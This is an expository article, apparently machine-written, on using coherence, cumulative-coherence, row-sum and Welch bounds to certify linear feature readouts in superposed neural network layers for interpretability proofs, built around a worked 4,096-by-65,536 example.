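# Coherence and compressed-sensing bounds for neural network proofs that cover every sparse combination of features

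## The problem of covering every small set of active features

Coherence bounds and compressed-sensing bounds are mathematical results about recovering a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from a much shorter list of weighted sums. They come from signal processing, where the long list is the signal and the short list holds the measurements. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent, have borrowed these results because a layer of a network appears to work similarly, holding a few items at a time from a very large set in a space too small to give each item its own place. The bounds matter most to people who want to prove something about a network, since a proof has to cover every combination of items that could occur together, including those no test has tried.

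### Features, readouts and interference

A layer of width d turns each input into a vector of d numbers, its activations. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, such as being a question or being about dogs. Each feature has a numerical value on each input and is active when that value is nonzero. In the simplest account, each feature i has a fixed unit vector aᵢ, its feature direction, and the activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value xᵢ. This sum can be written as Ax, where x is the vector of feature values and A, called the dictionary, is the d-by-m matrix whose columns are the m feature directions.

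Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear representation. They distinguish it from linear accessibility, the further claim that each value can be recovered with a linear readout, which is an inner product of the activations with a fixed vector. Linear representation does not imply linear accessibility, because a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions is in superposition, and some of its feature directions must overlap.

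The plainest readout of feature i uses the feature's own direction. Since aᵢ has length 1, the reading is

⟨aᵢ, Ax⟩ = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩,

where the sum runs over the active features j other than i. The first term is the value one wants. The sum is the interference. A readout may also use some other vector bᵢ, in which case ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ takes the place of ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ and xᵢ picks up a factor ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩, which ought to be close to 1. This freedom is worth having. As Garg and colleagues point out, the overlap that does the damage is the one between a feature's readout vector and the other features' directions, so two feature directions can lie close together and still allow accurate readings.

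*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, represent three features. Each pair of vectors has inner product −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, its reading is correct, but the two absent features each read −1/2. If feature 2 is also active with value 1, the reading of feature 1 drops to 1/2. If all three have value 1, the vectors cancel and the activations are zero, as they are when no feature is active, so no method of reading, linear or otherwise, can tell the two inputs apart. Whether superposition works therefore depends on how many features are active at once. An input is k-sparse if at most k of its features are active.

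### What a proof is and what it costs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the notion of proof that fits this problem and tested it on very small transformers. Each proof has two parts. The first is a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, made once, that the number is a valid bound whatever the weights are. A record of running the computation on a particular network then proves the bound for that network.

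Gross and colleagues wanted lower bounds on average accuracy. For a dictionary, the computation would take A and return an upper bound on reading error. The argument would have to show that no k-sparse input with values in the permitted range causes a larger error in any reading. Such a computation is a certificate for the dictionary.

Such a proof is better when it is shorter and its bound is tighter. Length in practice means the number of arithmetic operations, and tightness is the ratio of the bound to the true figure. For an upper bound on error, a ratio of 1 is perfect and larger ratios are looser. Tighter bounds tend to require longer proofs. Running the network on every input gives the exact answer but takes an enormous number of operations. It is also possible to state a bound without looking at the weights. Two unit vectors never have an inner product above 1, so k active features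 never shift a reading by more than k. This bound requires no computation, but it is vacuous, meaning true and of no use.

This section counts only the work of checking a proof. In 2025 Jason Gross, the lead author, told the podcast host Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that the work of finding a proof normally does not count, including the training of whatever tool supplies the features. Even weeks of computation spent finding a dictionary would therefore normally be left out.

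The bounds discussed from here on assume that the features are known and additive, meaning that A is given and the activations equal Ax. In a toy model this is true by construction. In a trained network, as Shi and colleagues stress, the directions are usually unknown and researchers have to estimate them, commonly with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The rebuilt activations never match exactly. If the true activations are Ax + r, where r is the part that the dictionary misses, the reading of feature i gains an extra term ⟨aᵢ, r⟩, which can be as large as the length of r. For example, if the proof tolerates an error of 0.5 and r can have length 0.3, only 0.2 remains for interference.

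An interference bound is a theorem about A and applies to the network only as far as A describes it, so a proof about the network itself must also bound r. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives such a proof for crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several layers at once. Its total error combines the gap between the real and reconstructed activations with the error from interactions among features. With current crosscoders, the resulting bound for a full model is vacuous.

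### Active sets as cases

A proof that takes less computation than running every input has to sort the inputs into groups and handle each group as a whole. This case analysis is worthwhile when the inputs in a group behave alike, so that a single worst-case calculation covers them all.

A proof about feature readings can naturally treat each active set, the set of features with nonzero values on an input, as one case. Infinitely many inputs share an active set because the values can vary continuously, but the interference on all of them is the same linear expression in those values. If the values lie between −1 and 1, the interference is largest when each of the other active features takes the value 1 or −1, whichever makes its term positive. The short sum of those terms therefore bounds the interference for every input with that active set.

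Another reason to cover every active set, and not only the common ones, is that testing on typical data is most likely to miss rare combinations. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", two features that often occur together and whose directions may overlap so that each reinforces the reading of the other. A network gets no such help when it has to handle "Christmas in July".

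The difficulty is the number of cases. The following example serves for all the calculations to come.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Width of the layer, d | 4,096 |
| Number of features, m | 65,536 |
| Largest number of features active at once, k | 32 |
| Feature values | between −1 and 1 |
| Tolerated reading error | 0.5 |
| Pairs of features | about 2 × 10⁹ |
| Active sets | about 5 × 10¹¹⁸ |

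These sizes are realistic. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides dictionaries for Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B with 8 and 32 times as many features as the model's width of 4,096. The example's ratio of 16 falls between them. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trained autoencoders for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, with 131,072 features and settings from 16 to 256 active features, including 32. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) used the same number of features with 64 active.

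The range from −1 to 1 is a choice of units, because multiplying all the values by a constant multiplies the interference by the same constant. When each feature is either active (1) or inactive (0), the tolerance of 0.5 ensures that the active features can be identified. If the error in every reading is less than 0.5, a threshold at 0.5 correctly separates the active features from the inactive ones.

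The last row of the table counts every way of choosing at most 32 features out of 65,536. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives this count as a sum of binomial coefficients, and nearly all of it comes from the sets with exactly 32 members. Checking them all at a billion billion sets per second would take more than 10⁹³ years. Sampling does not help much with a proof either, because a trillion randomly drawn sets would be less than one part in 10¹⁰⁶ of the total.

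### Pairs in place of sets

The same 65,536 features form only about two billion pairs. Computing the inner product of every pair takes roughly 9 × 10¹² multiplications, which one graphics processor can do in seconds. The interference formula depends only on these inner products and the feature values, so the table of pairs already determines the worst reading on every active set. It remains open whether a fast computation on that table can bound all the sets together, without checking them one at a time, and how much looser that bound would be than the exact worst case.

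Gross told Filan about a similar choice in proofs that follow features through a whole network. Bounding the error from each feature separately takes the least computation, but Gross expected it to give horrendous bounds. Considering triples or larger groups gives tighter bounds but makes the proofs longer. Pairs were the sensible place to start. Doing less work than checking every pair is hard even for the basic task of certifying that a collection of random vectors is nearly perpendicular. Gross said that finding a method faster than computing all the pairwise inner products would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless the vectors are chosen systematically instead of at random.

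For one restricted task, checking pairs of features is enough to cover every k-sparse input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider features that are on or off and require only that the network identify the active ones, using a readout with an adjustable threshold for each feature. They prove that some choice of thresholds gives the right answer on every k-sparse input if and only if the pairwise inner products satisfy a certain condition. Bounding the error of a numerical readout is a different task, but the theorem shows that the number of sets alone does not make the problem hopeless.

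Two constants summarise a dictionary for this purpose. The coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different feature directions. The restricted isometry constant δₖ, which Candès and Tao introduced in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2005), is the smallest δ for which the dictionary multiplies the squared length of every k-sparse vector by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Computing the coherence requires only the inner products between pairs of features. The restricted isometry constant covers every set of k features by definition, which makes it a strong premise for a theorem but difficult to compute.

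Theorems about sparse inputs also differ in the kind of guarantee they give. A uniform guarantee holds for a given dictionary on all k-sparse inputs at once. Garg and colleagues require this kind, with a single dictionary and a single set of readout vectors that keep every reading within the tolerance on every k-sparse input. A fixed-set guarantee holds with high probability for any one active set chosen before the dictionary is drawn at random. Vompa proves fixed-set guarantees, which need far less width.

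The running example shows how much the two guarantees differ. For a random dictionary with no other noise, Vompa's argument gives an upper bound of 2m·exp(−dε²/2k) on the probability that some reading is off by ε or more. With the example's numbers, the exponent is −16 and the bound is about 0.015. So for any one active set, with values that do not depend on the dictionary, all 65,536 readings are within 0.5 at least 98.5 percent of the time. This is useful for typical inputs, but readings could still fail on 1.5 percent of the active sets, which is more than 7 × 10¹¹⁶ of them, and the bound does not identify which. It also does not apply directly to a trained dictionary, because the directions were not drawn at random. A proof that covers every small set of active features needs a uniform guarantee for the particular dictionary being used.

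## Bounding interference from pairwise overlaps

The overlap of two features is the inner product ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ of their directions. The simplest bound on interference uses only one number from these overlaps, the coherence μ. Sharper bounds use more of the overlaps, and the sharpest gives the exact worst-case error of each reading.

### The coherence bound

Suppose that feature i is inactive and k other features are active. The reading of feature i ought to be 0, so all of it is error. Each active feature j contributes xⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, where xⱼ is at most 1 in size and the overlap is at most μ. The total therefore satisfies

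|Σ xⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| ≤ Σ |xⱼ| |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| ≤ kμ.

If feature i is active, at most k − 1 other features can interfere with it, so the bound drops to (k − 1)μ. Garg and colleagues use kμ for every feature. A uniform guarantee needs this larger bound because readings must also be accurate when feature i is absent and all k active features can interfere. A dictionary meets tolerance ε whenever kμ < ε.

Both figures matter when the task is to tell active features from inactive ones. Let the active values have sizes between x_min and x_max. An inactive feature then reads at most kμx_max, and an active one reads at least x_min − (k − 1)μx_max. A threshold can separate the two if the first number is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

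k < ½(1 + x_min/(μx_max)).

*Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) proves this condition for a convolutional network, where k counts only the nonzero values within a neighbourhood, and subtracts a further term for noise. The condition allows fewer active features when some are weaker than others. With a coherence of 0.1, it allows 5 active features if their values are equal in size, but only 2 if the weakest is half as strong as the strongest.

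### Cumulative coherence

The coherence bound is calculated as if every overlap were as large as the largest one. If a dictionary of 65,536 features contains a single pair of near-duplicates with an overlap of 0.9, the bound is 0.9k, even when the other two billion overlaps are tiny.

In *Greed is Good*, Tropp (2004) called coherence a blunt instrument for this reason and introduced a finer measure, the cumulative coherence μ₁(k). It is the largest possible sum of absolute overlaps between one feature and k others. Many later authors call it the Babel function. It equals μ when k is 1, and it never exceeds kμ, because each overlap in the sum is at most μ.

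The gain can be large, as in Tropp's example of a sequence of decaying pulses, each starting one step after the last. The overlap of pulses i and j is β to the power |i − j|. The coherence is β, so the coherence bound kβ grows without limit as k increases. The cumulative coherence stays below 2β/(1 − β), because a pulse overlaps appreciably only with its near neighbours. For β = 0.1 and k = 32, the coherence bound is 3.2 and the cumulative coherence is about 0.22. At a tolerance of 0.5, the coherence bound certifies at most 4 active pulses, while the cumulative coherence certifies any number. The pulses are linearly independent, so they are not in superposition. A dictionary with more features than dimensions cannot have such a favourable pattern of overlaps, so the gain is smaller.

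Researchers already compute this measure for dictionaries from trained networks. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied it to autoencoders trained on four vision models, on the grounds that one large overlap can make the coherence misleadingly high. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applied it to language-model embeddings, both for the whole dictionary and for the features that were active together. One type of autoencoder it tested picks features one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. Compared with standard autoencoders and ones that keep a fixed number of the largest values, this type had more overlap across the whole dictionary but less among the features it used together. A uniform guarantee has to use the score for the whole dictionary, so this type would get the worse certificate even though the features it uses together overlap less.

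### The row sum is the exact worst case

Cumulative coherence is still a single figure for the whole dictionary. In the example with one pair of near-duplicates, it is at least 0.9, so the dictionary fails at a tolerance of 0.5 because of two features out of 65,536. Giving each readout its own bound is more informative. For feature i, let Rᵢ(k) be the sum of its k largest absolute overlaps with other features. This is called the row-sum bound because the overlaps of feature i fill one row of the table. The largest Rᵢ(k) over all features is μ₁(k).

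For values between −1 and 1, the row sum is the exact worst error of the reading over all k-sparse inputs. The proof has two steps.

1. No input does worse. Take any k-sparse input on which feature i is inactive. The interference is at most the sum of |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| over the active features j. There are at most k of them, so this sum cannot exceed the sum of the k largest absolute overlaps, which is Rᵢ(k). If feature i is active, at most k − 1 others interfere, and the error is at most Rᵢ(k − 1), which is no larger.

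2. Some input does exactly this badly. Choose the k features with the largest absolute overlaps with feature i. Give each the value 1 if its overlap is positive and −1 if it is negative. Every term xⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is then equal to |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩|, and the terms add up to Rᵢ(k). This input is k-sparse and its values are in the permitted range.

For a linear readout, sorting one row of the table therefore finds the worst active set, without a search through the enormous number of possible sets. Each active feature adds its own term to the error, independently of the others, so the worst set consists of the features with the largest terms, and the tightness ratio is exactly 1. Tropp's definition of cumulative coherence also appears to require a search over every set of k features, but sorting avoids it there too.

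The argument also works for features with different ranges. If feature j takes values between −uⱼ and uⱼ, multiplying each absolute overlap by uⱼ before picking the k largest again gives an exact result. This matters for trained dictionaries, where a strong feature with a modest overlap can cause more interference than a weak feature with a large one.

This exactness holds over all k-sparse inputs, some of which may never occur. If two features are never active together, their overlap never affects a reading. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, call this unrealized overlap. They measure interference by multiplying the overlap of two features by how often the two are active together and by the average product of their values when they are. Such averages describe typical inputs, on which many of the terms cancel, but they cannot replace the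 row sum in a proof that covers every combination.

A row sum also covers only one reading at a time. The input that is worst for one feature is usually not the worst for another, so adding up the row sums overstates the total error across all readings. The restricted isometry constant δₖ is better suited to this combined error. Coherence also bounds δₖ through the inequality δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) set as an exercise in *Mathematics of Data Science*.

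### Three directions in a plane

In the earlier example of three unit vectors at 120 degrees, each row of the table holds two overlaps of −1/2, so the coherence is 1/2 and the row sums are R(1) = 1/2 and R(2) = 1.

With two active features, the row sum gives a worst-case error of 1. The proof reaches this error for feature 1 by setting features 2 and 3 to −1, matching the signs of their overlaps with feature 1. The activations are then −a₂ − a₃, which equals a₁ because the three directions add up to zero. The reading of feature 1 is therefore 1, although feature 1 is absent. Any method of reading that did better on this input would fail when feature 1 is active alone at value 1, because the activations are identical.

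When all three features have value 1 and cancel, every reading has an error of 1. The formula for active features gives (k − 1)μ = 2 × 1/2 = 1, so even this crude bound is exact here. Using kμ instead would give 1.5, which no input can reach because only two others interfere with each feature.

### Values that cannot be negative

Many features have no natural negative values. For example, a text cannot mention dogs to a negative degree. Most work on sparse autoencoders, including Costa and Tolooshams's, takes active values to be positive. The proof above uses negative values to turn negative overlaps into positive errors. If values lie between 0 and 1, that step fails, so we have to sum positive and negative overlaps separately.

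Let Pᵢ(k) be the sum of the k largest positive overlaps in row i, and let Nᵢ(k) be the sum of the absolute values of the k most negative ones. If a row has fewer than k overlaps of one sign, the sum for that sign includes all of them. The possible values of the interference on feature i are then exactly those from −Nᵢ(k) to Pᵢ(k), so the worst error is the larger of Pᵢ(k) and Nᵢ(k). The proof is the same as before, with every chosen feature set to 1.

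The restriction to positive values improves the bound by at most a factor of 2. The k largest absolute overlaps split into positive and negative ones, so Rᵢ(k) is at most Pᵢ(k) + Nᵢ(k), and the larger of these two sums is at least half of Rᵢ(k). Garg and colleagues use a similar step to prove a lower bound on width. Among 2k large overlaps, at least k must have the same sign.

Adding a constant to the reading can recover some of the loss. If the interference runs from −Nᵢ(k) to Pᵢ(k), subtracting the midpoint of that range reduces the worst error to (Pᵢ(k) + Nᵢ(k))/2. In the plane with all three features allowed, the interference runs from −1 to 0, so adding 1/2 to each reading cuts the worst error from 1 to 1/2. No method can do better, because the two extremes give the same activations and no single answer is closer than 1/2 to both 0 and 1. The bias term in a sparse autoencoder's encoder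 can supply this constant, and Costa and Tolooshams list bias compensation among the ways autoencoders accommodate interference.

For features that are simply on or off, the separate sums also show exactly when a threshold works. The highest reading of feature i when it is off is Pᵢ(k). The lowest when it is on is 1 − Nᵢ(k − 1). Some threshold separates the two cases if and only if

Pᵢ(k) + Nᵢ(k − 1) < 1.

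In the plane with k = 2, the left side is 0 + 1/2, so any threshold between 0 and 1/2 correctly identifies the active features. The reading of an absent feature can be off by 1, but this error always lowers the reading, moving it away from the threshold. With k = 3, the left side is 1 and no threshold works.

Replacing both sums with cumulative coherence gives the condition μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1, which is sufficient but no longer necessary. Tropp proved that under this condition two nonlinear methods, orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit, recover all values exactly, whatever their size, on every k-sparse input. Under the same condition, a linear readout with a threshold recovers only which on-off features are active.

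### Readout vectors that differ from the feature directions

So far each feature's own direction has served as its readout. With some other vector bᵢ, the error of the reading is

(⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ − 1)xᵢ + Σ xⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩.

The first term appears when ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ is not exactly 1. If the readout vectors are the columns of a matrix B, then BᵀA, which Shi and colleagues describe as governing the linear readout, contains all the inner products in this formula. Row i of BᵀA − I lists the coefficients of the error. By the same argument as before, the exact worst error for values between −1 and 1 is the sum of the k largest absolute values among all entries in that row, now including the diagonal one.

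A sparse autoencoder needs this form because its encoder vectors act as readouts and its decoder vectors as feature directions. Costa and Tolooshams point out that the resulting interference need not be symmetric, so feature j can strongly disturb the reading of feature i while feature i barely disturbs that of feature j. They split the encoder's response into four terms: a mismatch in its response to its own feature, cross-talk from other features, the bias, and a contribution from the part of the activations that the dictionary misses. Because they define a feature's value as the encoder's output, these terms must sum to zero on active features. When the true value is known independently, as in a toy model, their sum is the reading error.

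A bound that uses only the overlaps between feature directions can be useless even for a good dictionary. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case from nearly perpendicular unit vectors a*, b* and one cᵢ for each feature. The feature directions are aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a*, and the readouts are bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*. (The multiplier is adjustable, and 3 is an example.) Any two feature directions have an overlap of about 0.9 after scaling to unit length, because they share the large component 3a*, so the coherence bound is a useless 0.9k. But the shared components hardly contribute to ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, because a* and b* are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ. If no two of the starting vectors, including a* and b*, overlap by more than μ, the reading error is below 16kμ, which can be as small as one likes in a wide enough layer.

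If the feature directions in this construction have length 1, the readout vectors need a length of about 10 to respond correctly to their own features. They can then magnify anything in the activations that the dictionary fails to explain by up to 10 times. Garg and colleagues also prove that such arrangements are impossible when both kinds of vector have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small. Each readout must then point nearly along its own feature's direction, and different feature directions must be nearly perpendicular.

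### What the computation costs

Forming the table takes about m²d multiplications. When the readouts are the feature directions themselves, the table is symmetric and half as many multiplications suffice, which is the 9 × 10¹² already counted for the running example. Picking the k largest entries from each row takes on the order of m² comparisons in total, or about 4 × 10⁹ in that example, which is negligible beside the multiplications.

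The sharpest bound therefore takes little more computation than the crudest, since even the coherence requires every overlap. For an explicit table, the only extra work is selecting the largest entries in each row, though Tropp remarks that cumulative coherence is harder to compute than coherence. The whole table would fill 17 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, but a program does not need to store it. It can compute a block of rows at a time, keep the 32 largest entries of each row, and discard the rest. Running totals of these entries, in descending order, give the row sums for every k up to 32, which determine the largest number of active features that each readout can tolerate.

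A rigorous certificate should also allow for rounding error. In single-precision arithmetic, the computed inner product of two unit vectors with 4,096 entries can be off by up to about 0.00024. For 32 overlaps, this adds less than 0.01 to the bound.

The computation grows with the square of the number of features, so ten times as many features means a hundred times as much work. The open problems that Gross described to Filan stand in the way of a faster method for random vectors, but systematically chosen vectors can make the computation unnecessary. For example, Tropp mentions dictionaries made of several orthonormal bases whose coherence is 1/√d by construction. Training does not produce such dictionaries by default. Gross suggested that one might have to rearrange a network so that what happens to work on average works systematically.

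### The running example

Suppose that the feature directions in the running example are independent and uniformly random. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angles between such vectors, suitably scaled, approach a normal distribution as the dimension grows. The overlaps have an average of 0 and a standard deviation close to 1/√d, which is 1/64 or about 0.016, so a typical pair of features interferes very little.

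The coherence depends on the most extreme of two billion pairs. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, proved that it approaches 2√(ln m/d), which gives 0.104 here and makes kμ about 3.3. They also found its limiting distribution. Using that distribution to correct for finite size lowers the estimate to a median of 0.098, with nine draws in ten between 0.094 and 0.104, and gives a better estimate of 3.1 for kμ.

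A row sum adds the 32 largest of a readout's 65,535 absolute overlaps. Under the normal distribution, these lie beyond about 3.5 standard deviations. They average 3.7 standard deviations, or 0.058, so they add up to about 1.87. The largest row sum among the 65,536 readouts, which is the cumulative coherence, is about 2.0.

| Bound | Value at k = 32 | Largest k certified at tolerance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
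| Coherence, kμ | 3.1 | 5 |
| Cumulative coherence, μ₁(k) | 2.0 | 6 |
| Row sum of a typical readout | 1.87 | 7 |

The coherence bound certifies 5 active features because 5 × 0.098 is 0.49, just under the tolerance of 0.5. In about a quarter of random draws, the coherence exceeds 0.1 and the bound certifies only 4. A typical row sum is 0.45 for 7 active features and 0.51 for 8, so most readouts stay within the tolerance at 7. Cumulative coherence certifies only 6 because it uses the largest row sum, and with 7 active features a few dozen of the 65,536 readouts exceed the tolerance.

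Restricting values to the range from 0 to 1 changes little. A random row has about as many positive overlaps as negative ones, and its 32 largest positive overlaps still add up to about 1.78. The number of active features certified for all readouts rises from 6 to at most 7. Adding a constant to the readings does not help much either, because the range of interference is already nearly centred on zero.

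At k = 32 the coherence bound is about 1.6 times the true worst error, so it is worth replacing with row sums, but the row-sum bound is still almost four times the tolerance. No proof can tighten it further, because the row sums are exact. For a typical feature, there is an input with 32 other features active, each overlapping with it by at most about 0.07, on which the feature is absent but its readout is 1.87. Certifying 32 active features at this tolerance would require better-arranged directions, a different way of reading out the features, or a reason to exclude the worst inputs.

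## What the layer's width permits

In the running example, the bound kμ certifies 32 active features only if the coherence is below 1/64, or about 0.0156. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.098, which is too high. A better arrangement could lower the coherence, but d and m set a lower bound on it. The information theorist Lloyd Welch published the simplest such bound in 1974.

### The Welch bound

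Let G = AᵀA be the m-by-m matrix of overlaps between feature directions. Its diagonal entries are all 1 because every feature direction has length 1. The derivation combines the trace of G (the sum of its diagonal entries) with its rank (the number of linearly independent rows).

1. The trace of G is m, and the trace of any matrix equals the sum of its eigenvalues.
2. The rank of G is at most d, because the directions lie in d dimensions, so at most d eigenvalues are nonzero. If at most d nonzero numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least m²/d.
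3. The squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix have the same total as its squared entries. The diagonal accounts for m of that total, so the squared overlaps add up to at least m²/d − m, which equals m(m − d)/d.
4. These squares occupy m(m − 1) places in the table, and the largest is at least as big as the average. Therefore

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.0151, which gives 0.499 when multiplied by 33 and 0.514 when multiplied by 34. So the bound kμ cannot certify more than 33 active features at a tolerance of 0.5, however the 65,536 directions are arranged in 4,096 dimensions.

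A dictionary attains equality in the Welch bound exactly when it is an equiangular tight frame. The frame is tight when the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, so that AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and equiangular when the overlaps all have the same absolute value. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane form such a frame, and the formula gives their coherence of 1/2.

A tight frame that is not equiangular can be useless. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the example of several copies of one orthonormal basis placed side by side. The average squared overlap is then minimal, but every direction has exact duplicates, so the coherence is 1. They also found that random directions come within 0.05 percent of the smallest possible average when each feature has its best linear readout. All 40 matrices from published autoencoders and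 models were 0.55 to 20 percent away from it. A near-minimal average is therefore not evidence of a good arrangement, and it is a poor guide to the largest overlap. In the running example, the coherence of random directions is more than six times the Welch value.

### An arrangement that nearly meets the bound

Equiangular tight frames exist only for certain combinations of d and m, and the running example is not one of them. If such a frame existed, the table of overlaps would be G = I + μS, where every off-diagonal entry of S is 1 or −1. The eigenvalues of G would be 0 and 16, so those of S would be −1/μ and 15/μ, with 1/μ = √4369. Because S has only whole-number entries and √4369 is irrational, S could have −√4369 as an eigenvalue only if it also had +√4369, which is not one of its two eigenvalues.

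Mutually unbiased bases come very close. Two orthonormal bases are mutually unbiased if every vector of one has an overlap of exactly 1/√d, in absolute value, with every vector of the other. According to *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008), d dimensions hold at most d/2 + 1 such bases, and Kerdock codes, a family of binary codes, supply that many in certain dimensions. These dimensions include powers of 4, such as 4,096. *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013) credits the original construction to Cameron and Seidel.

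In 4,096 dimensions there are 2,049 of these bases. Any 16 of them contain 65,536 directions with a coherence of exactly 1/64. The worst reading error with 32 active features is exactly 0.5, so this dictionary keeps the error below 0.5 for up to 31 active features. It also works for 32 if the features are on-off, because the reading is at most 32/64 for an absent feature and at least 33/64 for a present one. A threshold between those two values identifies every active set correctly.

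The running example is therefore feasible at its actual width, and random directions fall far short of what the layer permits.

### Why the coherence certificate needs width k²/ε²

As Shi and colleagues explain, the Welch bound translates directly into a required width. If there are at least twice as many features as dimensions, the fraction (m − d)/(m − 1) is at least 1/2, and the coherence is at least 1/√(2d). The condition kμ < ε then forces

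d > k²/(2ε²).

When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the fraction approaches 1 and the required width approaches k²/ε². In the running example, k²/ε² is 4,096, which is why the mutually unbiased bases meet the tolerance exactly. The Welch bound itself requires a width of at least 3,856 in this example.

When there are many more features than dimensions, doubling the number of active features requires four times the width, and so does halving the error. For on-off features, there is no reason to require an error much below 0.5.

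### When features vastly outnumber dimensions

As m grows with d fixed, the Welch bound levels off at 1/√d, but the true minimum coherence keeps rising towards 1 because more directions have to fit into the same space. At most d(d + 1)/2 directions can be equiangular, which is about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. Beyond that number, the Welch bound is never exact, and other bounds become stronger.

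Many of these bounds come from a method that Philippe Delsarte introduced in the 1970s. It starts with a polynomial f, chosen so that for every set of m directions, the sum of f(⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩) over all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself, is at least m²f₀, where f₀ is the average of f over the overlap of two random directions. Suppose that f₀ is positive and that f is zero or negative at every overlap between −μ and μ. Then only the m pairs of a direction with itself can add anything positive, so the sum is at most m·f(1), and therefore m ≤ f(1)/f₀. Choosing f(t) = t² − μ², for which f₀ is 1/d − μ², gives the Welch bound. Polynomials of higher degree give stronger results for large m, and linear programming, a standard optimization technique, can search for the best one.

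In 1978 Kabatiansky and Levenshtein used this method to bound the size of spherical codes, which are sets of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all below a chosen value s. A dictionary with coherence μ, together with the negatives of its directions, is a spherical code of 2m vectors. Up to factors that grow more slowly than exponentially in d, their bound is e^(Rd), where the rate R depends on s. For small s the rate is close to (s²/2)(ln(2/s) + 1/2). Setting s = ε/k gives a required width of order k² log m/(ε² log(k/ε)). For exponentially many features, the coherence certificate therefore needs a width greater than k²/ε², and this width grows with the logarithm of m.

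This rate was the best known for high dimensions until August 2026, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced an exponential improvement. An unreleased AI model found the proof and formalized it in the proof checker Lean. *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds* (2026) explains the idea for the closely related problem of binary codes. The classical argument attaches one line to each codeword, and the new argument replaces that line with a subspace of exponentially large dimension that varies with the codeword.

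"Exponential" here means that the rate R became smaller, and for small overlaps the change is slight. Salmon (2026) compares the rates in *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*. For inner products up to 0.5, the rate falls by about 1 percent, from 0.2779 to 0.2749. For those up to 0.10, it falls from 0.017595 to 0.017589. In a layer of width 4,096, the second change lowers the limit on the number of vectors, which is around 10³¹, by about 2.5 percent.

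Salmon also determined the exact rate Delsarte's method can reach. At 0.10 it agrees with the August result to eight decimal places, so any noticeable improvement there would need another method. The true maximum could still be much lower, because the best rate Salmon lists for codes known to exist is 0.0050, less than a third of the upper bound.

The new bounds change nothing for the running example, where the Welch bound remains the relevant limit. They apply when the permitted overlap stays fixed as the width grows, whereas the example needs an overlap of 1/√d. At a width of 4,096 and an overlap of 1/64, the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein rate on its own would allow about 15 vectors. The mutually unbiased bases supply more than eight million directions with that overlap, so the factors that the rate leaves out dominate here.

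### Whether the cost belongs to the certificate or to the problem

The Welch bound limits dictionaries that pass the test kμ < ε. A dictionary could fail this test and still allow accurate readings. Shi and colleagues point out that the test's weakness therefore does not rule out a better construction.

For example, Garg and colleagues' construction of strongly correlated feature directions, described earlier, also works when it starts from the 16 mutually unbiased bases. Giving a* and b* each their own new dimension makes them perpendicular to each other and to all the original directions, so every reading stays exactly the same. With the earlier multiplier of 3, each readout vector is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's direction, with a cosine of only 0.1.

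Low coherence among feature directions is thus sufficient but not necessary for accurate linear readings. However, the width in this example stayed about the same, which leaves open whether a better pair of dictionary and readouts could work with a much smaller width.

Garg and colleagues nearly determine the smallest width d at which some dictionary and some set of linear readouts give a uniform guarantee with errors below ε. They prove that a width of O(k² log m/ε²) is enough and that, for a fixed ε, a width of Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) is necessary. Here O and Ω denote upper and lower bounds up to a constant factor. The two bounds differ by a factor of roughly log k, and both are close to quadratic in k. Nonlinear recovery methods can work with a width only proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

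### The random construction

For the upper bound, Garg and colleagues set every entry of the dictionary to 1/√d or −1/√d by a fair coin toss and use each feature's own direction as its readout. All columns then have length 1. The overlap of two columns is an average of d independent signs, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, gives

P(|⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2).

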